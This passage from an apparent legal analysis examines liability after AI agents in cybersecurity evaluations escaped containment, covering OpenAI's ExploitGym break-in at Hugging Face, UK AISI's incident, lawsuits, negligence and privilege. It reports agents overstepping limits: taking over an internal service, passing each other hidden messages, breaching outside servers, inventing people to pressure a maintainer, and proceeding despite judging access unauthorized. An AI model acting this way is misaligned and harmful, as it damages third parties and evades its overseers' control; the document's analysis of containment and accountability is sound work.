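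An alert that nobody acts on can leave the evaluator worse off. Before the alert, the evaluator can argue that the break-in was an accident. If the run continues for six hours after the alert, a claimant or prosecutor can argue that the evaluator knowingly allowed the break-in. The person on duty therefore needs the authority and the technical means to stop the agent without asking the developer, including at night.

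The notification plan should cover the evaluator's other customers as well as the victims. Anthropic notified Irregular four days after suspending its tests. Same-day notice would be better, because an evaluator may be running the same environment for several developers. The plan should also include a way to reach an organization that doesn't respond. On July 30, Anthropic was still trying to contact one of the three organizations, though it had notified all the affected parties by September.

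### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

On August 31, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had asked every organization testing its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- **Isolation.** By default, the environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model itself. The evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- **Checks before the first run.** The model looks for ways out of the environment under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task has a solution, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look outside.
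- **Explicit scope.** Every prompt states the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. It gives the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that no connection exists.
- **Live monitoring.** A monitor that has been given the scope follows the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

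After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them with these practices in place. It says it also follows the practices internally.

The practices would probably have prevented the four incidents, since the first practice alone should have revealed the open connection. As published, however, they do not mention getting permission from the targets' owners, checking fictional names against real ones, or notifying outsiders. Some of the wording would also be hard to enforce, such as the statement that a partner "should ideally" test the environment at length. A contract should use "must" and specify who does each check.

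In US federal courts, a claimant generally can't use safety measures that a company adopted after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. This rule encourages companies to fix problems without fear that the fix will count against them. But if Anthropic denied having any control over Irregular's environment, a claimant could try to use the new requirements to show that it had some. Many federal courts have also held that the rule doesn't protect a company's investigation of what went wrong. That could matter because Anthropic wrote in July that both companies could have checked the internet connection and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

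The rule also does not protect evaluators in cases about later accidents. An evaluator that leaves a connection unchecked in 2027 will struggle to argue that the danger was unknown.

### When internet access is deliberate

UK AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

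In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no resulting harm, although it says several attempts came close to succeeding.

The activity began on July 25. On July 28, UK AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems, and staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. They later worked with GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left and notify its users. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that UK AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered the activity.

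A dispute over the Irregular incidents would mainly be about who failed to check the connection, while a dispute over UK AISI's test would be about whether the decision to allow internet access was reasonable. UK AISI says it had accepted the risk with earlier models but did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access each time. A dated justification would show that the testers weighed the risk of that model, but it could hurt them if it listed a danger they then did nothing about.

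Deliberately giving an agent internet access also makes monitoring harder, because an alarm triggered by any outside connection no longer works. The evaluator has to control what the agent does online. It could allow connections only to approved addresses and block the agent from opening accounts, sending messages or uploading files. A person should watch each run, and the prompt should state what the agent must not do. According to Out-Law, UK AISI had not explicitly told its agents what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

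A website owner who lets the public download software has not agreed to let an agent attack the site or deceive its users. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms of service. If a test requires an agent to do more than an ordinary visitor may do, the evaluator needs the owner's express consent.

### Whether realistic tests need the internet

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical because real attackers use the internet. An agent without access may fail only because it can't look up a recent security flaw or download a common tool. The developer could then underestimate the model and release it with safeguards that are too weak. A convincing simulation is also hard to build, and a model that detects gaps in it may behave differently than it would in real use.

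This is a good argument for some access but not for an unrestricted connection. An evaluator can host copies of many common tools on its own network. UK AISI already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations and is now adding them to these hacking tests, which suggests that restricted access is practical.

With unrestricted access, an agent deceived a real person without anyone telling it to, which UK AISI had not expected. But the maintainer had not agreed to take part in an experiment. A test with a simulated maintainer or a volunteer might have revealed the same tendency without putting a public software project at risk.

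Anthropic's new practices allow internet access in some evaluations. For its unreleased models, Anthropic will first work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of scope. This condition seems right, because the outsiders who bear the risk have no say in the decision.

In the invented example, the evaluator could spend the first two weeks on a closed network stocked with common tools. It could then rerun the tasks the agent failed, giving the agent access to a short list of approved websites and having a person watch every run. If the results barely changed, the developer would have little reason to ask for a wider connection. If they improved a lot, the evaluator would have evidence that the access was worth its risk, and could add more sites one at a time with their owners' permission.

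## Deciding who is liable when a test causes harm

A company that loses money because someone else's AI agent broke into its systems may find that no body of law quite fits. Hacking statutes cover many financial losses but usually require that a person knew of or intended the access. Negligence law requires only carelessness but often excludes purely financial losses. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raises both problems. Two lawsuits in California over the break-in come from a nonprofit and the state, not from Hugging Face.

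### What OpenAI was testing and what it knew

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not plan to release, and it had switched off the usual filters. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could get software through an internal download service.

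According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face. They coordinated by leaving messages for one another in the download service.

What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack matters to almost every claim. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August:

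| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet during training runs | Around this time, one team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the download service | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and decided that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and began repairs |
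| July 7–8 | Regained internet access on July 8 | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Took administrator control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert on July 19 led to an investigation. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21 |

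The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw some internal data. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted roughly two and a half days. The nonprofit's complaint puts the number of agents at about 700, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

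Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the break-in, it knew an AI agent was responsible but not which model. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI itself claimed to have learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI reports that its own alert came first and that it contacted Hugging Face after finding the stolen credentials. Even by OpenAI's account, the company did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after the attack ended.

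### Whether a developer can commit a crime through an agent

The main offense in the CFAA, the federal hacking statute, requires a person to access a computer "intentionally" and without authorization. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" because it wanted to prosecute people who clearly meant to enter someone else's system.

Former Justice Department lawyers disagree about whether a company could meet this test through its agents. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior official, who thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the break-ins. Nobody told the agents to enter another network, and Raj expects prosecutors to have trouble attributing an agent's intentions to its developer. Michael Zweiback, who once led the cybercrime section of the US attorney's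 office in Los Angeles, says the department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. One CFAA offense covers reckless damage, but only when the damage results from intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's network out of curiosity and recklessly crashes it can face up to five years in prison, even without meaning to crash anything. To convict someone under the CFAA for a reckless test, a prosecutor must therefore also prove that the person intentionally accessed a computer without authorization.

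A prosecutor could try to prove that in several ways:

1. **Through an employee.** Federal courts hold a company criminally responsible for a crime that an employee commits on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit. The prosecutor would need to find someone at OpenAI who wanted the agents to enter other companies' systems, or perhaps someone who was practically certain that they would.
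2. **Through willful blindness.** The Supreme Court held in 2011 that a person is willfully blind if they believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. Courts can treat this as knowledge, but whether it can establish intent is less clear.
3. **By combining what several employees knew.** In 1987, a federal appeals court let a jury add together the knowledge of different employees at the Bank of New England. Other courts have been reluctant to build a guilty intention out of pieces that no single person held.
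4. **Through the agents' own reasoning.** One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. But US law does not treat a model as a person who can commit a crime, and an influential restatement of agency law calls computer programs "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. A company is answerable for what its tools do, but a tool has no knowledge to pass on to it.

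Raj's view seems right on the published facts. In June, staff looked into the alert and misjudged it, which suggests carelessness more than willful blindness. The alert also concerned OpenAI's own network, and knowing that agents had misused that network is different from knowing that they would attack someone else's. Internal messages could change this assessment if, for example, they showed that someone chose not to find out where the agents' internet traffic was going.

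FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". By September 24, the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation of the break-ins.

The UK's Computer Misuse Act leads to a similar result, because even its offense of recklessly impairing a computer applies only if the accused knew the act was unauthorized.

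In the invented example, the evaluator's staff probably committed no crime on day 9 if none of them knew that the agent could reach the company's server. If an engineer logged in to that server on day 11 with the stolen password to see what the agent did, the engineer would be intentionally accessing it without authorization, even with a good motive.

### The nonprofit's suit and the bar on blaming the AI

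The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. It alleges that OpenAI violated section 502 of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to access a computer, or cause someone to access it, "knowingly and without permission". Because section 502 covers causing access, it suits a case about AI agents better than the main offense in the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does.

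Section 502 also lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer sue for its losses, but LASST is neither. The group therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. A claimant can use it to enforce many other statutes, including ones that give the claimant no right to sue.

LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group sued OpenAI because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not taking action (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

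#### Did LASST lose anything?

Since 2004, a private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST alleges that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the break-in. It had given three briefings.

A 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court supports this argument. The California Medical Association had spent an estimated 200 to 250 staff hours responding to an insurer's policy that it believed harmed doctors and patients. The court held that an organization can have standing, the right to sue, if it spends resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. Money spent preparing the lawsuit does not count.

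OpenAI could answer that explaining AI risks to regulators is LASST's normal work, so the incident only changed the subject of its briefings. It could also argue that some of the hours were spent preparing the lawsuit. LASST can reply that its staff would otherwise have done something else, and that California sets no minimum loss. LASST's argument for standing looks respectable, but it depends on time records and on when the group decided to sue.

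In 2024, the US Supreme Court took a stricter view and held that an organization cannot "spend its way into standing". That ruling concerns federal courts, so a California court applying a California statute does not have to follow it.

#### What Civil Code section 1714.46 changes

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still raise other defenses and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

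OpenAI therefore cannot defeat the claim by arguing that the agents acted alone and that the company is not responsible for them. But LASST still has to prove each part of its case. Section 502 applies only if OpenAI acted "knowingly", so the company can still deny that it knew about the access, because that disputes part of the claim rather than blaming the AI.

The two arguments can sound alike in practice. If OpenAI argued that nobody there could have known what the agents were doing, LASST might object that this was the forbidden defense reworded. A court would probably let OpenAI present evidence of what its employees knew, because otherwise section 1714.46 would remove the crime's knowledge requirement, which the legislature could have done expressly but did not.

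LASST seems to have anticipated this. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). As evidence, LASST cites OpenAI's decisions to disable safeguards and to give agents tasks they could not solve as intended. Those decisions help show that the break-in was foreseeable, but they are weaker evidence that anyone knew about it.

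Section 1714.46 also refers to harm "to the plaintiff". LASST's own harm is its lost staff time, so OpenAI could question whether the section covers a suit that is really about damage to another company.

LASST's separate claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair may be easier to prove, because unfairness does not require knowledge. The group argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. California courts have used several tests of unfairness, one of which weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness.

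LASST wants court orders and attorneys' fees, not damages. One order would prohibit OpenAI from "knowingly accessing" other people's computers without authorization, directly or through agents. If nobody at OpenAI knew about the July attack, that order would not have prevented it. LASST also wants an order against unfair practices that threaten serious public harm, which would be more useful, although a judge may find it too vague to enforce. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

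### California's own suit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in the same court on November 16. The state also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, but as a public prosecutor Bonta doesn't have to show that his office lost money. The state's other claim is public nuisance, which in California means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its users and the public about its safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count may include cases in which an agent never reached anyone else's computer. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public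 information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

OpenAI replied that the state has singled it out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If other developers have the same problem, that could help OpenAI argue that its practices were normal for the industry, though it would not be a complete defense.

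The state wants an injunction, civil penalties and, according to Boone, any profits from the practices it challenges. The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts:

- If it counted 80 losses of control, the maximum would be 80 × $2,500, or $200,000.
- If it counted a misleading safety statement once for each of 1 million Californians who received it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion.

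California courts have accepted the second kind of count. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading communications about pelvic implants. The claim about OpenAI's statements could therefore be worth much more than the claim about its testing.

The nuisance claim is less certain. In 2017, a California appeals court held companies liable for creating a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. That helps the state, because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years. But lead paint was already in many thousands of homes, while the state's case against OpenAI depends largely on what future tests might do. OpenAI could argue that one attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public, and that it has since fixed the problem. The state's best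 response is probably to point to the other incidents, which it alleges include attacks on foreign government health databases.

### Florida's action and where the cases stand

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face incident. The original complaint relies on the state's consumer-protection statute and common law, and the Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct". A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

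On September 28, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the underlying suit accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. That could be a problem for the request about model development, because a temporary injunction normally has to protect against the harm alleged in the complaint. Florida would also have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting for the trial would cause irreparable harm.

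| Case | Court | Main legal basis | What the claimant wants | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law, based partly on Penal Code section 502 | Injunctions and attorneys' fees | Complaint filed September 29 |
| California v. OpenAI | San Francisco Superior Court | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Injunction, civil penalties and profits | Complaint filed November 16 |
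| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Circuit court in Highlands County | Consumer-protection statute and common law | Limits on model development and on minors' access, among other relief | Request for a temporary injunction filed September 28 |

None of these cases would compensate Hugging Face. To recover its losses, Hugging Face would have to sue or settle.

### Was OpenAI negligent?

To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The claim could succeed even though no employee knew about the attack.

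California's Civil Code imposes a general duty to use ordinary care, though courts make exceptions for policy reasons. OpenAI was running agents designed to attack computers on a system with a path to the internet. Harm to an outside company seems foreseeable, so a California court would probably find a duty, at least where the agents damaged property. An English court would compare the situation with earlier cases and might be more cautious about a new kind of claim.

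**Breach.** OpenAI can reasonably argue that it was not at fault for the technical flaws, because the agents used weaknesses in the download service that the service's developer did not know about. After the July 5 incident, OpenAI took the service offline, removed the shared credentials and blocked the known routes before testing resumed.

OpenAI's decision to resume is harder to defend. By July 7, different people at the company had seen forbidden internet access, messages between agents and a takeover of an internal service. OpenAI reports that the leaders handling the July incident did not recognize the importance of the message board, although the responders to the June alert had already identified one. In a negligence case, that explanation may hurt OpenAI more than it helps, because a reasonable developer would make sure its teams share such warnings. OpenAI also concedes that, with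 hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A court should judge OpenAI by what it could have known on July 7, and all three warnings came before then.

A claimant could also base a claim on how the models were trained. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that models sometimes received rewards after using unintended methods, which can make them more likely to use such methods again. The claimant would need an expert to show that a careful developer would have noticed this before July.

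To prove causation, Hugging Face would have to show that a particular precaution would probably have prevented its loss. One candidate is the system-level guardrails OpenAI uses in its products, which the company concluded would have identified the activity as unsafe. A capability test may need the filters off, but a monitor that only alerts a person need not distort the result.

The other candidate is the set of unsolved tasks. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Removing them, or giving agents an approved way to give up, might have prevented much of the activity. OpenAI could reply that a test without unsolved tasks can't show when a new model has become more capable. That is a good argument for keeping the tasks but running them in a better-contained environment.

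OpenAI could also argue that the agents' choices broke the chain of causation. Section 1714.46 rules out the simplest form of that argument in California. A court would be unlikely to accept a subtler one, because an attack is the obvious danger of testing a model's ability to attack.

Damage is probably the hardest part of a negligence claim. In many US states and in England, a person who carelessly causes only financial loss usually does not have to pay for it. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors cut a power cable and a steelworks had to stop production. The steelworks recovered £368 for the metal that was damaged in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It could not recover the £1,767 it would have earned from four more batches that it had no power to melt.

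California applies a similar rule. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The state's Supreme Court ruled against them in 2019. The court was concerned that a single accident could lead to claims from an almost unlimited number of people.

Hugging Face has a better claim than those businesses because the agents attacked it directly. It could argue that the court's concern does not apply when the only victims are the owners of the systems the agents entered. It could also argue that any altered servers are damaged property, but the law is unsettled on whether altering software or data counts as property damage, and copying data leaves the original intact. A customer who only lost access to Hugging Face for a day would be in much the same position as the businesses near the gas leak.

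In the invented example, the agent copied 300 records and may not have damaged anything. The company's $3 million loss might consist of investigation costs, notices to customers and lost sales. A court that applied the rule strictly could reject the entire negligence claim, even if the evaluator had been obviously careless. The hacking statutes would cover some of those costs, but only if the company could prove intent or knowledge.

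### When liability could be strict

Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who does not lock the cage, according to Tucker. The owner in Nelson's example is careless, but in US states and in England, people who keep tigers are generally liable for an injury even if they locked the cage properly.

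Courts are unlikely to treat a model as an animal, but US states have a broader rule for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Courts consider whether the activity is uncommon and whether it creates a high risk of serious harm that reasonable care cannot eliminate. Testing a model that can hack is uncommon. OpenAI's advice not to assume that any single control is "fully robust" could help a claimant show that the risk remains even when testers are careful.

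OpenAI could answer that care eliminates most of the risk, because a test with no path to the internet is safe enough. The rule also traditionally concerns physical harm to people, land or other property, so it would fit an agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators much better than one that copied source code. The English rule on dangerous things that escape from a person's land is narrower still, since it protects other people's land.

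Product liability is also a poor fit. It usually requires a defective product to have been supplied, and OpenAI had not released the research model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and will apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals will be able to claim under it for destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for professional purposes, but companies like Hugging Face will not be able to claim compensation.

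### Dividing fault between developer, evaluator and victim

When more than one party was careless, where the claim is heard can matter as much as the evidence. Suppose a court in the invented example accepts the negligence claim for the full $3 million. It finds the evaluator 50% at fault for not checking the connection, the developer 30% for telling the agent that no connection existed, and the company 20% for leaving an administrator's password on a public web page. The evaluator's insurer refuses to pay, so the evaluator has only its own $500,000. The developer can pay any amount.

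| Where the claim is decided | Evaluator pays | Developer pays | Company recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California or England | $500,000 | $1.9 million | $2.4 million |
| Florida | $500,000 | $900,000 | $1.4 million |
| Alabama | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In California and England, the company's own fault reduces its claim by 20%. It can collect the remaining $2.4 million from either defendant, so the developer has to cover what the evaluator can't pay. Florida generally limits each defendant's liability to its own share. Alabama is one of the few states where even slight negligence by the claimant usually defeats the whole claim. The developer and the evaluator may then shift money between themselves under their contract.

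A defendant might also blame whoever made the software that failed. In the real case, OpenAI could point to the flaws in the download service, or to the Hugging Face users whose credentials were already exposed on the internet. Courts would probably give limited weight to a flaw that nobody knew about. The exposed credentials would be a better basis for this argument, but nobody gains permission to use credentials just because they are public.

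### Proposals to change who pays

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed treating the training and deployment of the most advanced models as abnormally dangerous, so that developers would be strictly liable. He would also let courts award punitive damages after a smaller accident if the same conduct could have caused a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. The developer gains from the work and can choose how much risk to take, while the victim has no say in that risk. Strict liability would also spare victims having to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory, which would be very hard if, as the state alleges, even California's attorney general could not get full answers with subpoenas.

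The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage testing. A developer could avoid the risk of a break-in during a hacking test by skipping the test, but it would then release a model that nobody had checked. For ordinary accidents, the cost looks manageable. In the invented example, the expected loss from an unchecked connection is about $5,400, a little over 1% of the evaluator's fee. The objection is stronger for rare disasters, which a small evaluator cannot insure against.

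In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product-liability claim against AI developers. The bill mainly covers harm from defective products, so it might do little for someone harmed by an unreleased model. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts presume causation in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after failing to get agreement. A similar disclosure rule would have been useful to the victims of the 2026 break-ins, since the developers and evaluators held most of the logs.

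Other proposals would limit liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 bill, would protect developers from some lawsuits over mistakes by doctors and other professionals who use their products, if the developers publish technical information about those products. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed giving them one (Tucker).

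Supporters of liability limits argue that uncertain liability in 50 states could drive small companies out of the market, and that conditional protection would give developers a reason to follow safety standards. These arguments are stronger for a product whose users have agreed to its terms than for a test that harms a stranger. Hugging Face could not have negotiated for better precautions because it did not know about the test. Protecting OpenAI from liability would leave Hugging Face with the loss and give OpenAI less reason to prevent another one.

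A possible middle course is to adapt US nuclear liability law. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a major accident, and in return caps their total liability. A similar system for frontier AI could require developers to compensate outsiders for the direct costs of a break-in, without proof of fault, up to a fixed amount. Evaluators would remain liable for their own negligence. This seems fairer to outsiders than a shield and easier to insure than unlimited strict liability. But any cap set now would be partly a guess, because actuaries have only a few months of data on agents that escape from tests, compared with decades for nuclear plants.

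## Recording, disclosing and publishing results

A test that reveals a danger lets the developer fix it, but the test report also proves that the developer knew about the danger. If the model later harms someone, the claimant's lawyers will want that report. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke warn in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems* that opponents will look for such evidence, especially if the company can't show that it acted on the findings.

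Suppose testers get past a model's safeguards in 30 of 1,000 attempts, and in only 2 of 1,000 after engineers add a filter. Reports of both tests would be good evidence that the developer took care. If the developer had released the model without the filter, the first report would be strong evidence of negligence. Skipping the test also carries legal risk, since a claimant could argue that a careful developer would have run it.

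A developer can have lawyers direct the testing in the hope of keeping the results privileged, but court decisions suggest this will rarely work for routine safety tests.

### When privilege covers an evaluation

In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. Attorney-client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice. Work-product protection covers documents that someone prepares because they expect litigation. Roth and Wexler (2026) point out that under the federal rules it covers the parties' own material as well as their lawyers' work. In a civil case, an opponent can often overcome the protection for a party's own material by showing enough need.

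Neither protection covers the underlying facts. If an engineer learned from a privileged report that a model can switch off its monitoring, the other side's lawyers can still ask the engineer under oath whether it can.

Eichen and colleagues thought privilege would probably cover red teaming that a lawyer directs in order to advise on specific laws, though no court had ruled on this when they wrote. A test of whether a hiring tool discriminates is a good candidate if it is run so that lawyers can advise on employment law. A test of whether a model can break into computers usually isn't, because its main purpose is to help the developer decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. If the EU's Code of Practice or the developer's own published framework calls for the test, the developer would have run it even with no lawsuit likely.

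### What the data-breach cases suggest

The closest comparison is the report that a security firm writes after a data breach. In *Wengui v. Clark Hill PLC et al* (2021), federal judge James Boasberg ordered the law firm Clark Hill to give such a report to a former client whose information had become public after a hack. He did so even though the firm's outside lawyers had hired the investigators, Duff & Phelps, two days after the attack began, under an engagement letter that listed legal advice as the sole purpose.

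Boasberg looked at the report's purpose. Work-product protection applies only to a document created because of expected litigation, and almost any organization would investigate a breach to prevent another. Clark Hill argued that it had run two investigations, one by its usual security vendor for business purposes and one by Duff & Phelps for its lawyers. But there was no evidence that the usual vendor had produced any findings. The Duff & Phelps report contained pages of advice on improving security, and Clark Hill had shared it with its IT staff and the FBI.

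Capital One lost a similar dispute in 2020. Its outside lawyers had hired the security firm Mandiant after a breach (Faegre Drinker, *Disclosure Ordered of Data Breach Incident Response Report Prepared for Outside Counsel*, 2020), but the bank already had a contract under which Mandiant would analyze the cause of any breach (Akin Gump, *Protecting Privilege*). An AI evaluator whose standard contract promises a report after every escape would probably have the same problem.

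Other courts have reached similar results. Bracewell's *Privilege Dwindles for Data Breach Reports* describes an order against Rutter's, a convenience store chain. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* discusses *McClure*, an Australian case in which legal advice was one purpose of the reports but not the dominant one. English courts also ask about the dominant purpose when a company claims it prepared a document for litigation.

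Privilege can still protect an investigation with a genuine legal purpose. According to Akin Gump, a second Capital One report, by the accounting firm PwC, stayed privileged because the bank's general counsel had commissioned it separately to help the bank meet its legal duties. Most recipients could not print or share it, and the bank's auditor could read it but not keep a copy.

In October 2025, a federal appeals court protected two of FirstEnergy's internal investigations from disclosure. The energy company faced a bribery scandal and shareholder lawsuits. Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* that the company did not lose protection by later using the legal advice to make business decisions. The court found that FirstEnergy would not have investigated if it had not expected legal trouble. A developer whose AI agent has just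 escaped would find it hard to make the same claim, because it would need to find and close the security gap even if it expected no legal trouble.

### Two investigations, and the cost of secrecy

The judge in the Capital One case suggested using different vendors, scopes of work or teams, according to Hinshaw's *Capital One Loses Bid to Shield Post-Breach Report from Consumer Plaintiffs*. After the break-in on day 9 of the invented example, the evaluator and the developer could investigate how the agent got out and write a factual report that they expect to disclose. Each side's lawyers could then use it to write a confidential memo about liability. A second technical investigation would be better evidence of a separate legal purpose, but a 12-person firm may not be able to afford one.

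Trying to make the main technical report privileged could also make future tests less safe. The credit bureau Experian kept its breach report privileged partly because it withheld the full version from the team responding to the breach. Before the attack on Hugging Face, warnings about OpenAI's agents did not reach everyone who needed them. A developer that shares technical findings only with its lawyers risks the same failure.

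Privilege can also deprive a developer of useful evidence. Courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged material that helps its case while withholding related material that hurts it. In the filter example, the developer can't show a jury the second test, with its 2 successes, while withholding the first, with its 30.

### How sharing waives protection

Voluntarily giving a privileged communication to an outsider usually waives attorney-client privilege. Eichen and colleagues warn that regulators count as outsiders, and that disclosing a summary can lead a court to order disclosure of the full report. Work-product protection is harder to lose. In the FirstEnergy case, the court held that a company waives it only by disclosing the document to an adversary.

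A developer that sends its lawyers' draft analysis to the evaluator may lose the analysis's protection from disclosure if the two have become adversaries. They are business partners on day 8, but by day 12 each may want to blame the other for the open connection. An agreement to defend claims jointly can help, but courts differ on when they will accept one.

Asking a chatbot about a potential case carries a similar risk. According to White & Case, a US court held in *Heppner* that a defendant's conversations with an AI chatbot were not privileged and did not become privileged when he later gave them to his lawyer. The court suggested that the result might have been different if the lawyer had told him to use the chatbot. Roth and Wexler argue that work-product protection should potentially cover such conversations even if no lawyer told the person to use the chatbot. Until higher courts settle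 the matter, an evaluator that uses a model to analyze an incident for its lawyers should have the lawyers request the work in writing.

### In-house lawyers in the EU

In the United States and England, a company's communications with a lawyer it employs can be privileged. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that such communications are not privileged in the European Commission's competition investigations. Officials had copied emails between a manager and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court reasoned that an employed lawyer depends too much on the company to be fully independent.

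An earlier case limits the protection to independent lawyers entitled to practice in the European Economic Area, so a memo from a law firm in San Francisco may not qualify either. Both cases concern competition law, but the AI Office is part of the Commission, so a developer should expect it to take the same position under the AI Act. The developer should therefore get sensitive advice about an EU inquiry from an outside lawyer qualified in the EU. National courts apply their own member state's rules.

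### Preserving transcripts

The duty to preserve evidence for a US lawsuit can begin long before anyone sues. In the invented example, it probably begins on day 11, when the evaluator notices the copied records. The evaluator should then issue a litigation hold, a written instruction to staff and suppliers to stop deleting relevant material. If a cloud company deletes network logs after 30 days, the logs from day 9 will disappear on day 39 unless someone stops the deletion.

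The hold should cover more than the transcript of the run that went wrong:

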